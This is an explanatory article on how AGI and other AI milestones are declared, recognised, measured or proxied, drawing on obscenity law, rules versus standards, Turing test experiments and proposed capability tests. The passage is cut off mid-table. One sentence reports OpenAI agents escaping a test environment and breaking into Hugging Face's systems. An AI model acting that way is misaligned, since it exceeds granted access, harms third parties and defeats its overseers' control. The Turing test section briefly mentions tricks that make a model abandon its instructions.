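# Criteria for defining AI milestones in governance, forecasting and contracts

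## What is an AI milestone, and how can anyone decide that it has been reached?

An AI milestone is a level of AI capability, or of AI's effect on the world, that matters for some rule, forecast or payment when it is reached. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Others are narrower, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Researchers can use these terms loosely among themselves with little harm, but laws, company policies, bets and commercial contracts also attach consequences to reaching a milestone. The condition that brings a consequence into force is called the trigger, and somebody has to decide whether it has been met.

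In governance, reaching a milestone usually creates a duty. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions a clause in the company's Charter about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in "late-stage AGI development". If OpenAI recognised that stage too late, it would keep racing during the period the clause is meant to cover, and people outside the company would carry much of the risk. If it stopped racing too early, it would give up a commercial lead needlessly.

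In forecasting, the consequence is a score or a payout. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays one dollar if AGI arrives before the end of 2030. A trader who buys at 30 cents stands to gain 70 cents or lose 30. The outcome depends on the resolution criteria (the written terms of the question) and on the resolver (whoever decides whether they have been met). A wrong ruling takes money from the traders who were right and misleads anyone who later uses the market's record to judge how well its traders forecast.

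Commercial contracts use milestones to transfer money or rights. *Narrative power in the AI era*, an article by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, says that under the 2019 partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, declaring AGI could change Microsoft's licensing and intellectual property rights. An error in deciding whether such a milestone has been reached moves value from one company to the other, and the public may hardly notice.

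### Four ways of deciding

A party can declare that an AI milestone has been reached, people can recognise it on sight, a test can measure it, or a proxy can stand in for it. In practice people combine these methods, but the methods fail in different ways.

The quickest way to decide that a milestone has been reached is for someone to declare it. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang, the chipmaker's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI was already here. Huang was giving an opinion, but the same words can have legal force where a contract gives a party the power to make the declaration. The argument may then be less about the AI system than about whether the right person made the declaration in the right form. One problem is that the declarer often has an interest in the answer. Another is that the way people use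 the term changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) recounted that in September 2026 OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model Astra. An outsider cannot tell from such statements alone how much the systems had changed and how much the company's use of the term had changed.

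Recognition on sight means judging a system from experience with it, without a stated test. The economist Tyler Cowen did this when he called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in 2025. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before large companies took it up, told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did faster what he could do himself. He thought it still lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came years ago with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so he counts the early language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman. Goertzel and Agüera y Arcas both know the field well, and their disagreement seems to arise partly because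 they are looking for different things. This suggests that a judgement on sight often relies on an unstated criterion.

A measurable criterion here means a test fixed in advance whose result a third party could check. Somebody has to choose the tasks, the pass mark, the people whose performance serves as the comparison, and the conditions under which the system works. Kahn compared Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived with research papers from around the same time. The papers addressed what looked like the same question, but concluded that AGI had not arrived and proposed new ways to measure it.

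A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the capability. Training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, is a common proxy, and profit is another. An engineer or an accountant can calculate these without a theory of intelligence, but neither measures the ability directly. Engineers may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute, and a company may earn a great deal from a product with narrow abilities. A test score is also a proxy to some extent, since no test covers everything it is supposed to represent, but a test at least samples the ability in question.

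### OpenAI's definition of AGI

Nobody can declare, recognise or measure a milestone without some idea of what it is. The most influential definition of AGI is probably the one in OpenAI's Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported on the new document in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Three parts of the definition require judgement before anyone can check it against employment statistics.

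The word "most" needs a unit, but the definition doesn't specify whether to count kinds of work, workers or wages. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work and AI does better than people at six of them, which together employ 40% of the workforce and account for 30% of wages. The system would meet the definition if we count kinds of work, but not if we count workers or wages.

A milestone that uses the word "outperform" must specify which humans the system is compared with and on what measure. The humans might be average workers in the job or the best in the world, and the measure might be quality, speed or cost. Goertzel's account of Astra shows why the choice of measure matters, since a system that does only what he can do, but faster, outperforms him on speed and perhaps on nothing else.

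"Economically valuable" is the least stable of the three, because AI changes prices. If machines made translation almost free, translation would shrink as a share of what people pay for, and the work that kept its price would tend to be work that machines still did badly. A system could take over one trade after another and still be unable to do "most" of the work that remained valuable. A drafter could avoid this by fixing the list of work and its prices at a certain date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. The definition sets no such date. It also leaves unclear how to treat unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, which has value but no price.

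OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition than the Charter, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, value or autonomy. A system that answered every question better than people do but could not do a week's work unsupervised might meet this definition and fail the Charter's. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes new principles from Altman that put less weight on AGI than the Charter did. Anyone who writes "AGI as OpenAI defines it" into an agreement would be wise to name the document and the date.

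Even so, the definition clearly excludes a chess program and would include a system that did every office job better and more cheaply than any person. Systems between these extremes are harder to classify, because somebody has to supply the unit, comparison group and date that the definition leaves out.

### What the criterion is, and who applies it

Arguments about milestones often mix up two questions: what must be true for the milestone to have been reached, and who has the authority to decide whether it has. If two companies agree that a particular retired judge will decide whether a system meets the Charter definition, they will get an answer even if the definition is vague, though perhaps a poor one. They may get no answer from an exact criterion if nobody has the authority to run the agreed test, because each side can run it under conditions that suit it and publish its own score.

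The two complaints therefore need different remedies. A sharper definition would only partly answer the complaint that OpenAI would be judging its own case, because that complaint is about who decides. If the complaint is that nobody knows what "most" means, the problem is the criterion, and even a neutral judge would have to invent a meaning. American courts struggled with both problems for years over another common word that nobody could define.

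### "I know it when I see it"

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court held in *Roth v. United States* (1957) that obscenity falls outside that protection. Courts therefore had to decide what was obscene. In Ohio, three judges convicted Nico Jacobellis, who managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film, Louis Malle's *Les Amants*, and fined him $2,500. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), but the Justices who agreed on the result could not agree on the reason.

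Justice Potter Stewart explained his vote in a short concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome. He thought the Constitution allowed states to punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term further and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and added that the film in this case did not qualify. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, which quotes the passage, notes that he later complained that the phrase might become his epitaph.

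Justice Stewart used "I know it when I see it" for a narrow purpose, which people who quote the line tend to forget. He already had a category, hard-core pornography, and relied on recognition only to decide whether one film belonged in it. He expressed no doubt about that film. He was speaking for himself, so his phrase never became the Court's test.

Much of the disagreement in the case was about who should decide. Justice William Brennan, in an opinion that one colleague joined, rejected the suggestion that judges should treat a jury's finding of obscenity as all but conclusive. Because a constitutional right was at stake, he wrote, the Court had to make its own judgment. He also held that the "community standards" in the *Roth* test were those of the whole nation, so a film could not be lawful in one town and criminal in the next.

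The U.S. Supreme Court's later obscenity cases are a fair record of recognition on sight by a panel. In 1966 three Justices proposed a test under which prosecutors had to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", but it never won a majority. From 1967 the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five Justices, each applying a separate test, found the material protected. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Court counted 31 cases decided this way and complained that the practice had made it an unreviewable censorship board for the fifty states. The method settled individual cases but gave booksellers and lower courts very little help in predicting the next one.

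*Miller* concerned a man who had mailed unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books. Five Justices agreed on a three-part test to replace the 1966 formula. Under the new test, a work is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct specifically defined by state law in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

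Only the requirement that state law define the conduct comes close to a checklist. "Patently offensive" and "serious" still require judgement. The Court largely acknowledged this. It left the questions of prurience and offensiveness to juries, let them apply their own community's standards instead of the nation's, and accepted that two juries might disagree about the same material. Appeal courts kept the power to review constitutional claims. The limited improvement came from dividing one large question into smaller ones and specifying who would answer them.

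Four Justices dissented, including Stewart. He joined an opinion by Brennan, who had written several of the earlier formulas but had since concluded that no wording could adequately separate obscene material from protected speech. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court's ruling could send a man to prison under standards that did not exist when he mailed his brochures.

### Rules and standards

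Douglas's objection is about timing, which legal economists also use to separate rules from standards. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or other official decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to determine the right number in advance. Standards tend to take more effort to use, both for the person deciding how to behave and for the official who judges the behaviour later.

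Frequency of use then decides which is cheaper. Let W be the cost of writing the provision, A the cost of each application and n the number of applications. The total cost is W + nA, so a rule costs less than a standard when

n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule).

In an invented example, a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs $10 to write and $10 each time it is applied. The rule becomes cheaper overall after ten applications. Drivers make decisions about speed millions of times a day, which is a good reason to set a numerical speed limit.

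A milestone such as AGI usually arrives once, so n is 1, and the standard in this example costs 20 in total while the rule costs 101. A standard also lets a judge examine the real system later, whereas whoever drafts a rule today has to describe a system that nobody has seen.

High stakes, however, can make a rule cheaper than a standard even for a single use. When billions of dollars depend on the meaning of "most", each side has reason to spend heavily on the argument. If applying the standard then costs 200 instead of 10, its total cost is 210, while the rule still costs 101. People also use a standard more often than the number of rulings suggests. A resolver may rule on a forecasting question once, but every forecaster has to guess beforehand how that ruling will go. Investors and AI developers may plan around a trigger for years before it occurs. Kaplow argues that people are more likely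 to act in line with a rule than with a standard when they can find out at low cost how the rule applies to their plans. This is a considerable advantage for a safety duty, because a developer that can foresee the trigger has time to prepare.

A rule need not be precise or detailed in the right places. A crude rule catches cases it should leave alone and misses others it was meant to cover. The majority in *Miller* touched on this when it compared a willing "adult" one month past the age of majority with a willing "juvenile" one month younger. The law treats them differently, although nobody supposes that a month has made one of them mature. Legislators accept the error because birthdays are easy to check and age tracks maturity reasonably well over a large population. A compute threshold for AI models is just as easy to state, but its drafters have far fewer past cases from which to judge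 how well compute tracks a model's ability.

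## Do informed people agree when they see advanced AI?

Someone who can examine the actual system has less need for a crude cut-off such as an age limit or a compute threshold. People apply most concepts without first defining them, and this works well enough in much of ordinary life. Most people can tell a joke from an insult, though few could write down the rule they use. Experienced nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before they can say why.

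A judge may also be harder to game than a fixed test. A developer who knows the questions can train a model on them, but a person in conversation can change the subject, press on a weak answer or ask for something nobody prepared. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) makes roughly this case for live judges, contrasting them with narrow, static benchmarks, on which a high score may reflect memorised answers. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) observes that AI systems often surpass a difficult new benchmark within months, whereas a human judge can ask harder questions as the systems improve.

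All of this depends on competent judges agreeing with each other. If five of ten experienced people say that a system has reached the milestone and five say it hasn't, the ruling depends on whom somebody asks. Agreement isn't enough, because ten people can share a mistake, but without it recognition gives no single answer. Statisticians often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two judges would produce by luck:

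κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two judges each classify half of a set of AI systems as AGI. They would agree on half the systems by chance, so if they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5.

Public argument about AGI is less controlled evidence, because the people who speak up are self-selected, try different tasks and have often read each other's verdicts. Two episodes are still informative because, in each, well-informed people judged the same new model within about a week.

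### Tyler Cowen and o3

OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use tools while it reasons, on 16 April 2025. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, borrowed Justice Stewart's line about pornography, "I know it when I see it", and said that he had now seen AGI. He didn't expect much to follow from this. He wrote that people would take a long time to learn to use the technology properly and that he did not expect securities prices to move significantly.

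Cowen's argument is stronger than its tone suggests, because asking readers to judge the model by what they already expected of AGI guards against raising the standard each time a machine meets it. But the argument works only on readers who had pictured AGI as something that answers questions. Those who had pictured a machine that could hold down a job would learn little about whether the model qualifies from an afternoon of asking it questions.

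The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had ignored the definitions of the people who introduced the term, including the classic idea that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. His best point was that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. It is fair to ask for that explanation, since even someone who rejects definitions should be able to say how o3 differs from earlier models.

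Marcus also collected examples of o3 failing. Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, had found that it got about 87% of a set of integer additions right, where a cheap calculator gets 100%. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, had posted many examples of o3 making things up. Marcus and Cowen had quarrelled before, and much of the reply is personal, but the evidence of o3's failures doesn't depend on their quarrel.

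Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that given the problems of defining AGI, he did not know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 qualified (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought people could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". In his view, they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted.

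These three verdicts hardly conflict on the facts. Cowen could accept that o3 sometimes made addition errors, and Marcus acknowledged that such models do much better on some problems than on others. They disagreed about whether a system with such uneven abilities deserved the name.

Even people who agree that AGI has arrived disagree about the date. The novelist Robin Sloan (quoted in Willison, January 2026) thought that AGI was here because language models had become general, and that nobody would ever know exactly when it came. Agüera y Arcas also judges by generality and puts the arrival years before o3. If a payment had depended on the date, the parties could not have determined when it was due just because Cowen, Sloan and Agüera y Arcas agree that AGI exists.

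### GPT-6 Astra

The second episode began with a press briefing before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that for him personally it had, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, an Israeli report on the briefing.

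Brockman, who sees OpenAI's models before almost anyone else, was less sure which one would count as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also recalled that OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on a single point when AGI arrived, but said it had not turned out that way at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

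Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X on 6 September, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The post, reproduced in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentioned no criterion for AGI, but it did mention the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra and 400,000 more chips about to come online. Huang had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had offered a modest criterion, the ability to create a billion-dollar company. R&D World reported that an app that went viral and soon died away would have been enough for him, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

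Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reported. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that he was sure people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached the level of a well-educated adult. He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from one music service to another, and it succeeded only with three hours of his supervision. Astra had just scored very highly on a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet, according to The Next Web (2026).

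The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, reviewed the two executives' claims a week after the launch. Its review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It also cautioned against crediting Astra with another system's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem, but a different and more capable internal model had produced it. Observers impressed by a company's recent achievements can easily attribute all of them to the product they are looking at.

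Brockman and Huang named no test, but recognising advanced AI on sight doesn't require one. Other informed people looked at the same launch and did not share their verdict, which counts against it. The objections also have weak points. Halperin's experiment used an older model, and Walsh predicted failures but did not report any. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first, so some of the verdicts in the first week probably rested on published results and past experience.

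The critics also struggled to apply one standard consistently. Forrester pointed out that Marcus had helped to develop one definition of AGI but judged Astra by another, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The list is meant to specify what a well-educated adult can do, but one task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do.

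### The Turing test

The Turing test is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on recognition because, unlike arguments like these, it has a known correct answer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if the questioner can't reliably tell which is which. Nobody gives the questioner a list of criteria, but the experimenter knows who the human is and can mark the questioner right or wrong.

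Whether a program passes the Turing test depends heavily on the rules, as an early claim of a pass showed. In June 2014 organisers from the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, because a third of the judges at an event in London took it for human after five-minute conversations. Critics objected that the chatbot's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, excused its clumsy English and the gaps in its knowledge. They also objected to the pass mark. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and the organisers treated this forecast as a threshold. Rahimov and colleagues note that Turing never set a strict one.

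Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment was much more careful. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each questioner chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the questioner picked it as the human, so 50% means questioners did no better than chance.

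Some models received only an instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used some slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much about the world.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
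| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real humans by a wide margin. ELIZA's low score suggests that the questioners were not simply guessing. These results count against the idea that a live judge is hard to game. One paragraph of style instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more capable, and the model did better by seeming to know less. The result also shows why agreement is not enough, since nearly three in four questioners gave the same wrong answer.

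The questioners' reasons help explain this. They cited linguistic style most often, in 27% of cases, and many gave only a gut feeling. Only about 12% tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to matter most. The most accurate questioners said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions.

It is unclear whether expertise helps people tell AI from humans. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an online study, found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds of the test, were better at spotting them. In 2025, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. People are also not very good at recognising other humans. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where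 each questioner spoke to only one party, questioners judged real humans to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

Other researchers have had different results. Rahimov and colleagues describe one study without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time, and another in which they identified GPT-4 in nine of ten conversations. They criticise Jones and Bergen for paying no bonus for correct answers and for having the same people switch between asking and answering. In their own experiment, an off-the-shelf model passed an easy version of the test, a two-minute chat with one partner. It failed a harder version in which the questioner compared a human and an AI for five minutes, and the questioner and the human both earned a bonus if the questioner was right. Rahimov and colleagues changed the length, the comparison and the pay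 together, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Their result shows that the same model can pass or fail depending on the test conditions.

A newer replication got the opposite result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and predicted that judges would catch it. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen also had the model write its own role instructions, so that its performance could not be credited to a researcher's clever prompt.

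Of the 36 judges, 17 were right at the end, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen score this as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which gives 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard 95% interval around that score runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so judges might have a modest ability that the study was too small to detect. In individual exchanges, judges scored −0.35, considerably worse than chance, when they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma. Half of the judges began with that method. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life or for the known habits of language models.

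The same study suggests that people can often disagree even when they use written categories. The two researchers drew up five categories for the method a judge had used in an exchange and tried them out together. Each then sorted all 178 exchanges, and they disagreed on 69, with a kappa of 0.46.

Judges tend to do better with other material. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants identified the real group discussion 61% of the time when the other was generated by a language model.

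A system that fools a judge in a test like Jones and Bergen's can stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation. This matters a great deal for fraud, and it may matter for jobs that consist of such conversations. But passing is little evidence that the system can run a project for a month. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part. Unlike the test's judges, somebody deciding whether a system is AGI knows that it is a machine and can give it real work to do. The persona would probably not have deceived a judge who asked for a working computer program. Still, the experiments show that confident people can rely on misleading cues. They learned this only because somebody knew the right answers, whereas Cowen, Brockman and Walsh have no such answers to check their judgments against.

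### Why the disagreement persists

Some of the disagreement comes from vagueness. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared approaching AGI with driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Everyone knows where it is from far away, and its boundary becomes unclear only as they get close. People in 2015 could talk about AGI without much confusion because every existing system was far from it. Philosophers call a term vague when it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Someone who knew exactly how many grains were in a pile might still not know whether to call it a heap.

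AI systems leave far more room for borderline cases than heaps do, because they vary in dozens of abilities while a heap varies mainly in size. For example, two judges might agree that a system scores 95 out of 100 in mathematics and programming and 40 in everyday practical tasks, and both might require an average of at least 70 for AGI. A judge who weighs the two areas equally gets 67.5 and concludes that the system is not AGI. A judge who gives mathematics and programming twice the weight gets about 77 and concludes that it is. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree on every score.

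In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some arguments of this kind never end because they are about "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy. Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. The standards for the achievement can also change with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie also required that the rivals look back to a shared model, as artists might to an admired tradition.

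AGI fits much of this description. It is an achievement that companies want to claim, it has many parts, and the human mind serves as a rough shared model. The fit is imperfect because some arguments about AGI might stop if people couldn't use the term. People who argue about democracy usually want the word because they care about how a country should be governed, and they would keep arguing without it. If Cowen and Marcus had to predict how o3 would do on a list of tasks, without using the term "AGI", they might agree on many of them.

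To that extent they are using one word for different things. Cowen looked at answers to questions. Brockman stressed that Astra can operate a computer, while his Stratechery interviewer thought AGI had more to do with learning continuously from experience. Halperin wanted to be able to walk away while the machine did a chore. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, similarly guess that people in the o3 dispute have different areas of work in mind, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly by area.

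Money also affects what people are ready to recognise as AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that Huang praised in his post, and Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* made a similar complaint and added that Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman spoke. Altman had recently called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was sort of here, or at least close. Walsh told Information Age that the term was hardly irrelevant to a company that had to achieve AGI to keep raising money. Critics also have interests, though smaller ones. Marcus has a bet and a long public record of scepticism to defend.

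Outsiders should give a judgement less weight when the judge has an interest of this kind, especially if the judge names no test that others could repeat. The interest doesn't show that the judgement is false, however. Cowen and Mollick disagreed about o3 although neither was selling it, so financial interest can't fully explain why informed people disagree.

Investors are also informed judges in a way, and they lose money when they are wrong. After Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, which Roytburg lists among the companies most exposed to OpenAI's fortunes, rose 15%. Halperin thinks share prices reflect too many things to be a good signal and prefers inflation-adjusted, or real, interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about one point. Real rates have risen by three or four points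 since 2021, but they remain far below the roughly 10% that the highest growth forecasts would imply, and Astra barely moved them. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon. It doesn't refute Cowen, who thought that AGI had arrived and that markets would hardly react.

### Is there a threshold to see?

In their essay on o3, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "we'll know it when we see it" has failed as a criterion for AGI and will keep failing, because there is no threshold to see. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists could not doubt whether they had succeeded, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the effects were immediate. But AI abilities improve without reaching any point of special significance, and their economic effects depend on products, training, laws and habits that take decades to change.

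Narayanan and Kapoor then divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, depend on AI's effect on the world. They object that such an effect is not a property of the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and laboratory tests of the software can't reveal that. Others depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which nobody knows how to observe well. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can raise a benchmark score without making the system more useful.

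Narayanan and Kapoor use chess to show how easily intuitions differ. A language model may play chess poorly, but if it can use the internet, it could download a chess program and beat any human. Whether people call its chess superhuman will depend on whether they judge the model alone or the model together with the program. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and policymakers no information they can act on, and that people can only date AGI in retrospect. Brockman came close to the same view when he said that people looking back in a few years would probably date AGI to around the time he was speaking.

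A vague concept still has clear cases. No exact moment separates day from night, but noon is day and midnight is night. ELIZA is clearly not AGI, and a system that did every office job better than any person would be AGI under almost any definition based on ability. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that no natural line divides AGI from other AI, but this doesn't imply that the difference is unreal or unimportant.

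Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker on safety than on economics. They separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people choose to give it. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gaining access that nobody had chosen to give them. Still, people could see the danger without deciding whether the agents were AGI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the label adds little.

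Agreement about clear cases helps anyone who can wait until the answer is beyond dispute, but it helps very little while systems are in the disputed range, which may last for years. Cowen made his claim about o3 in April 2025. Almost 17 months and several generations of models later, Walsh still expected Astra to fail at things that an eight-year-old can do.

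## Do measurable criteria settle the matter?

Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do, but neither named a test that the other could run. A measurable criterion would at least give them the same result to argue about. Researchers have proposed many such criteria. The AGI Society compared Astra against a list that includes the Wozniak coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Nilsson employment test, which requires it to do paid human jobs. The proposals differ mainly in what they count as success, so a system can meet one and fail another even when both are measured correctly.

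### Human mental abilities

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a grid that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an expert one reaches the 90th percentile. The grid grades autonomy separately, so a system doesn't have to act on its own to count as general. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, recounts that the researchers rated the language models of the day "emerging AGI" and thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They described what suitable tests would look like but didn't supply any, so nobody could use the grid to settle a particular case.

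*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, sets out a procedure for comparing AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception; attention; memory; learning; reasoning; the generation of speech, text or actions; executive functions such as planning; and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties. Testers would give an AI system unpublished tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Testers could then calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

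This produces a profile of scores across ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues name no pass mark for AGI. They expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks, and they think one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Scoring above the median on all ten is a higher standard than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fall short.

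Burnell and colleagues have not scored any real system. They found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The list has ten parts worth ten points each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper also publishes scores on this scale.

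| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
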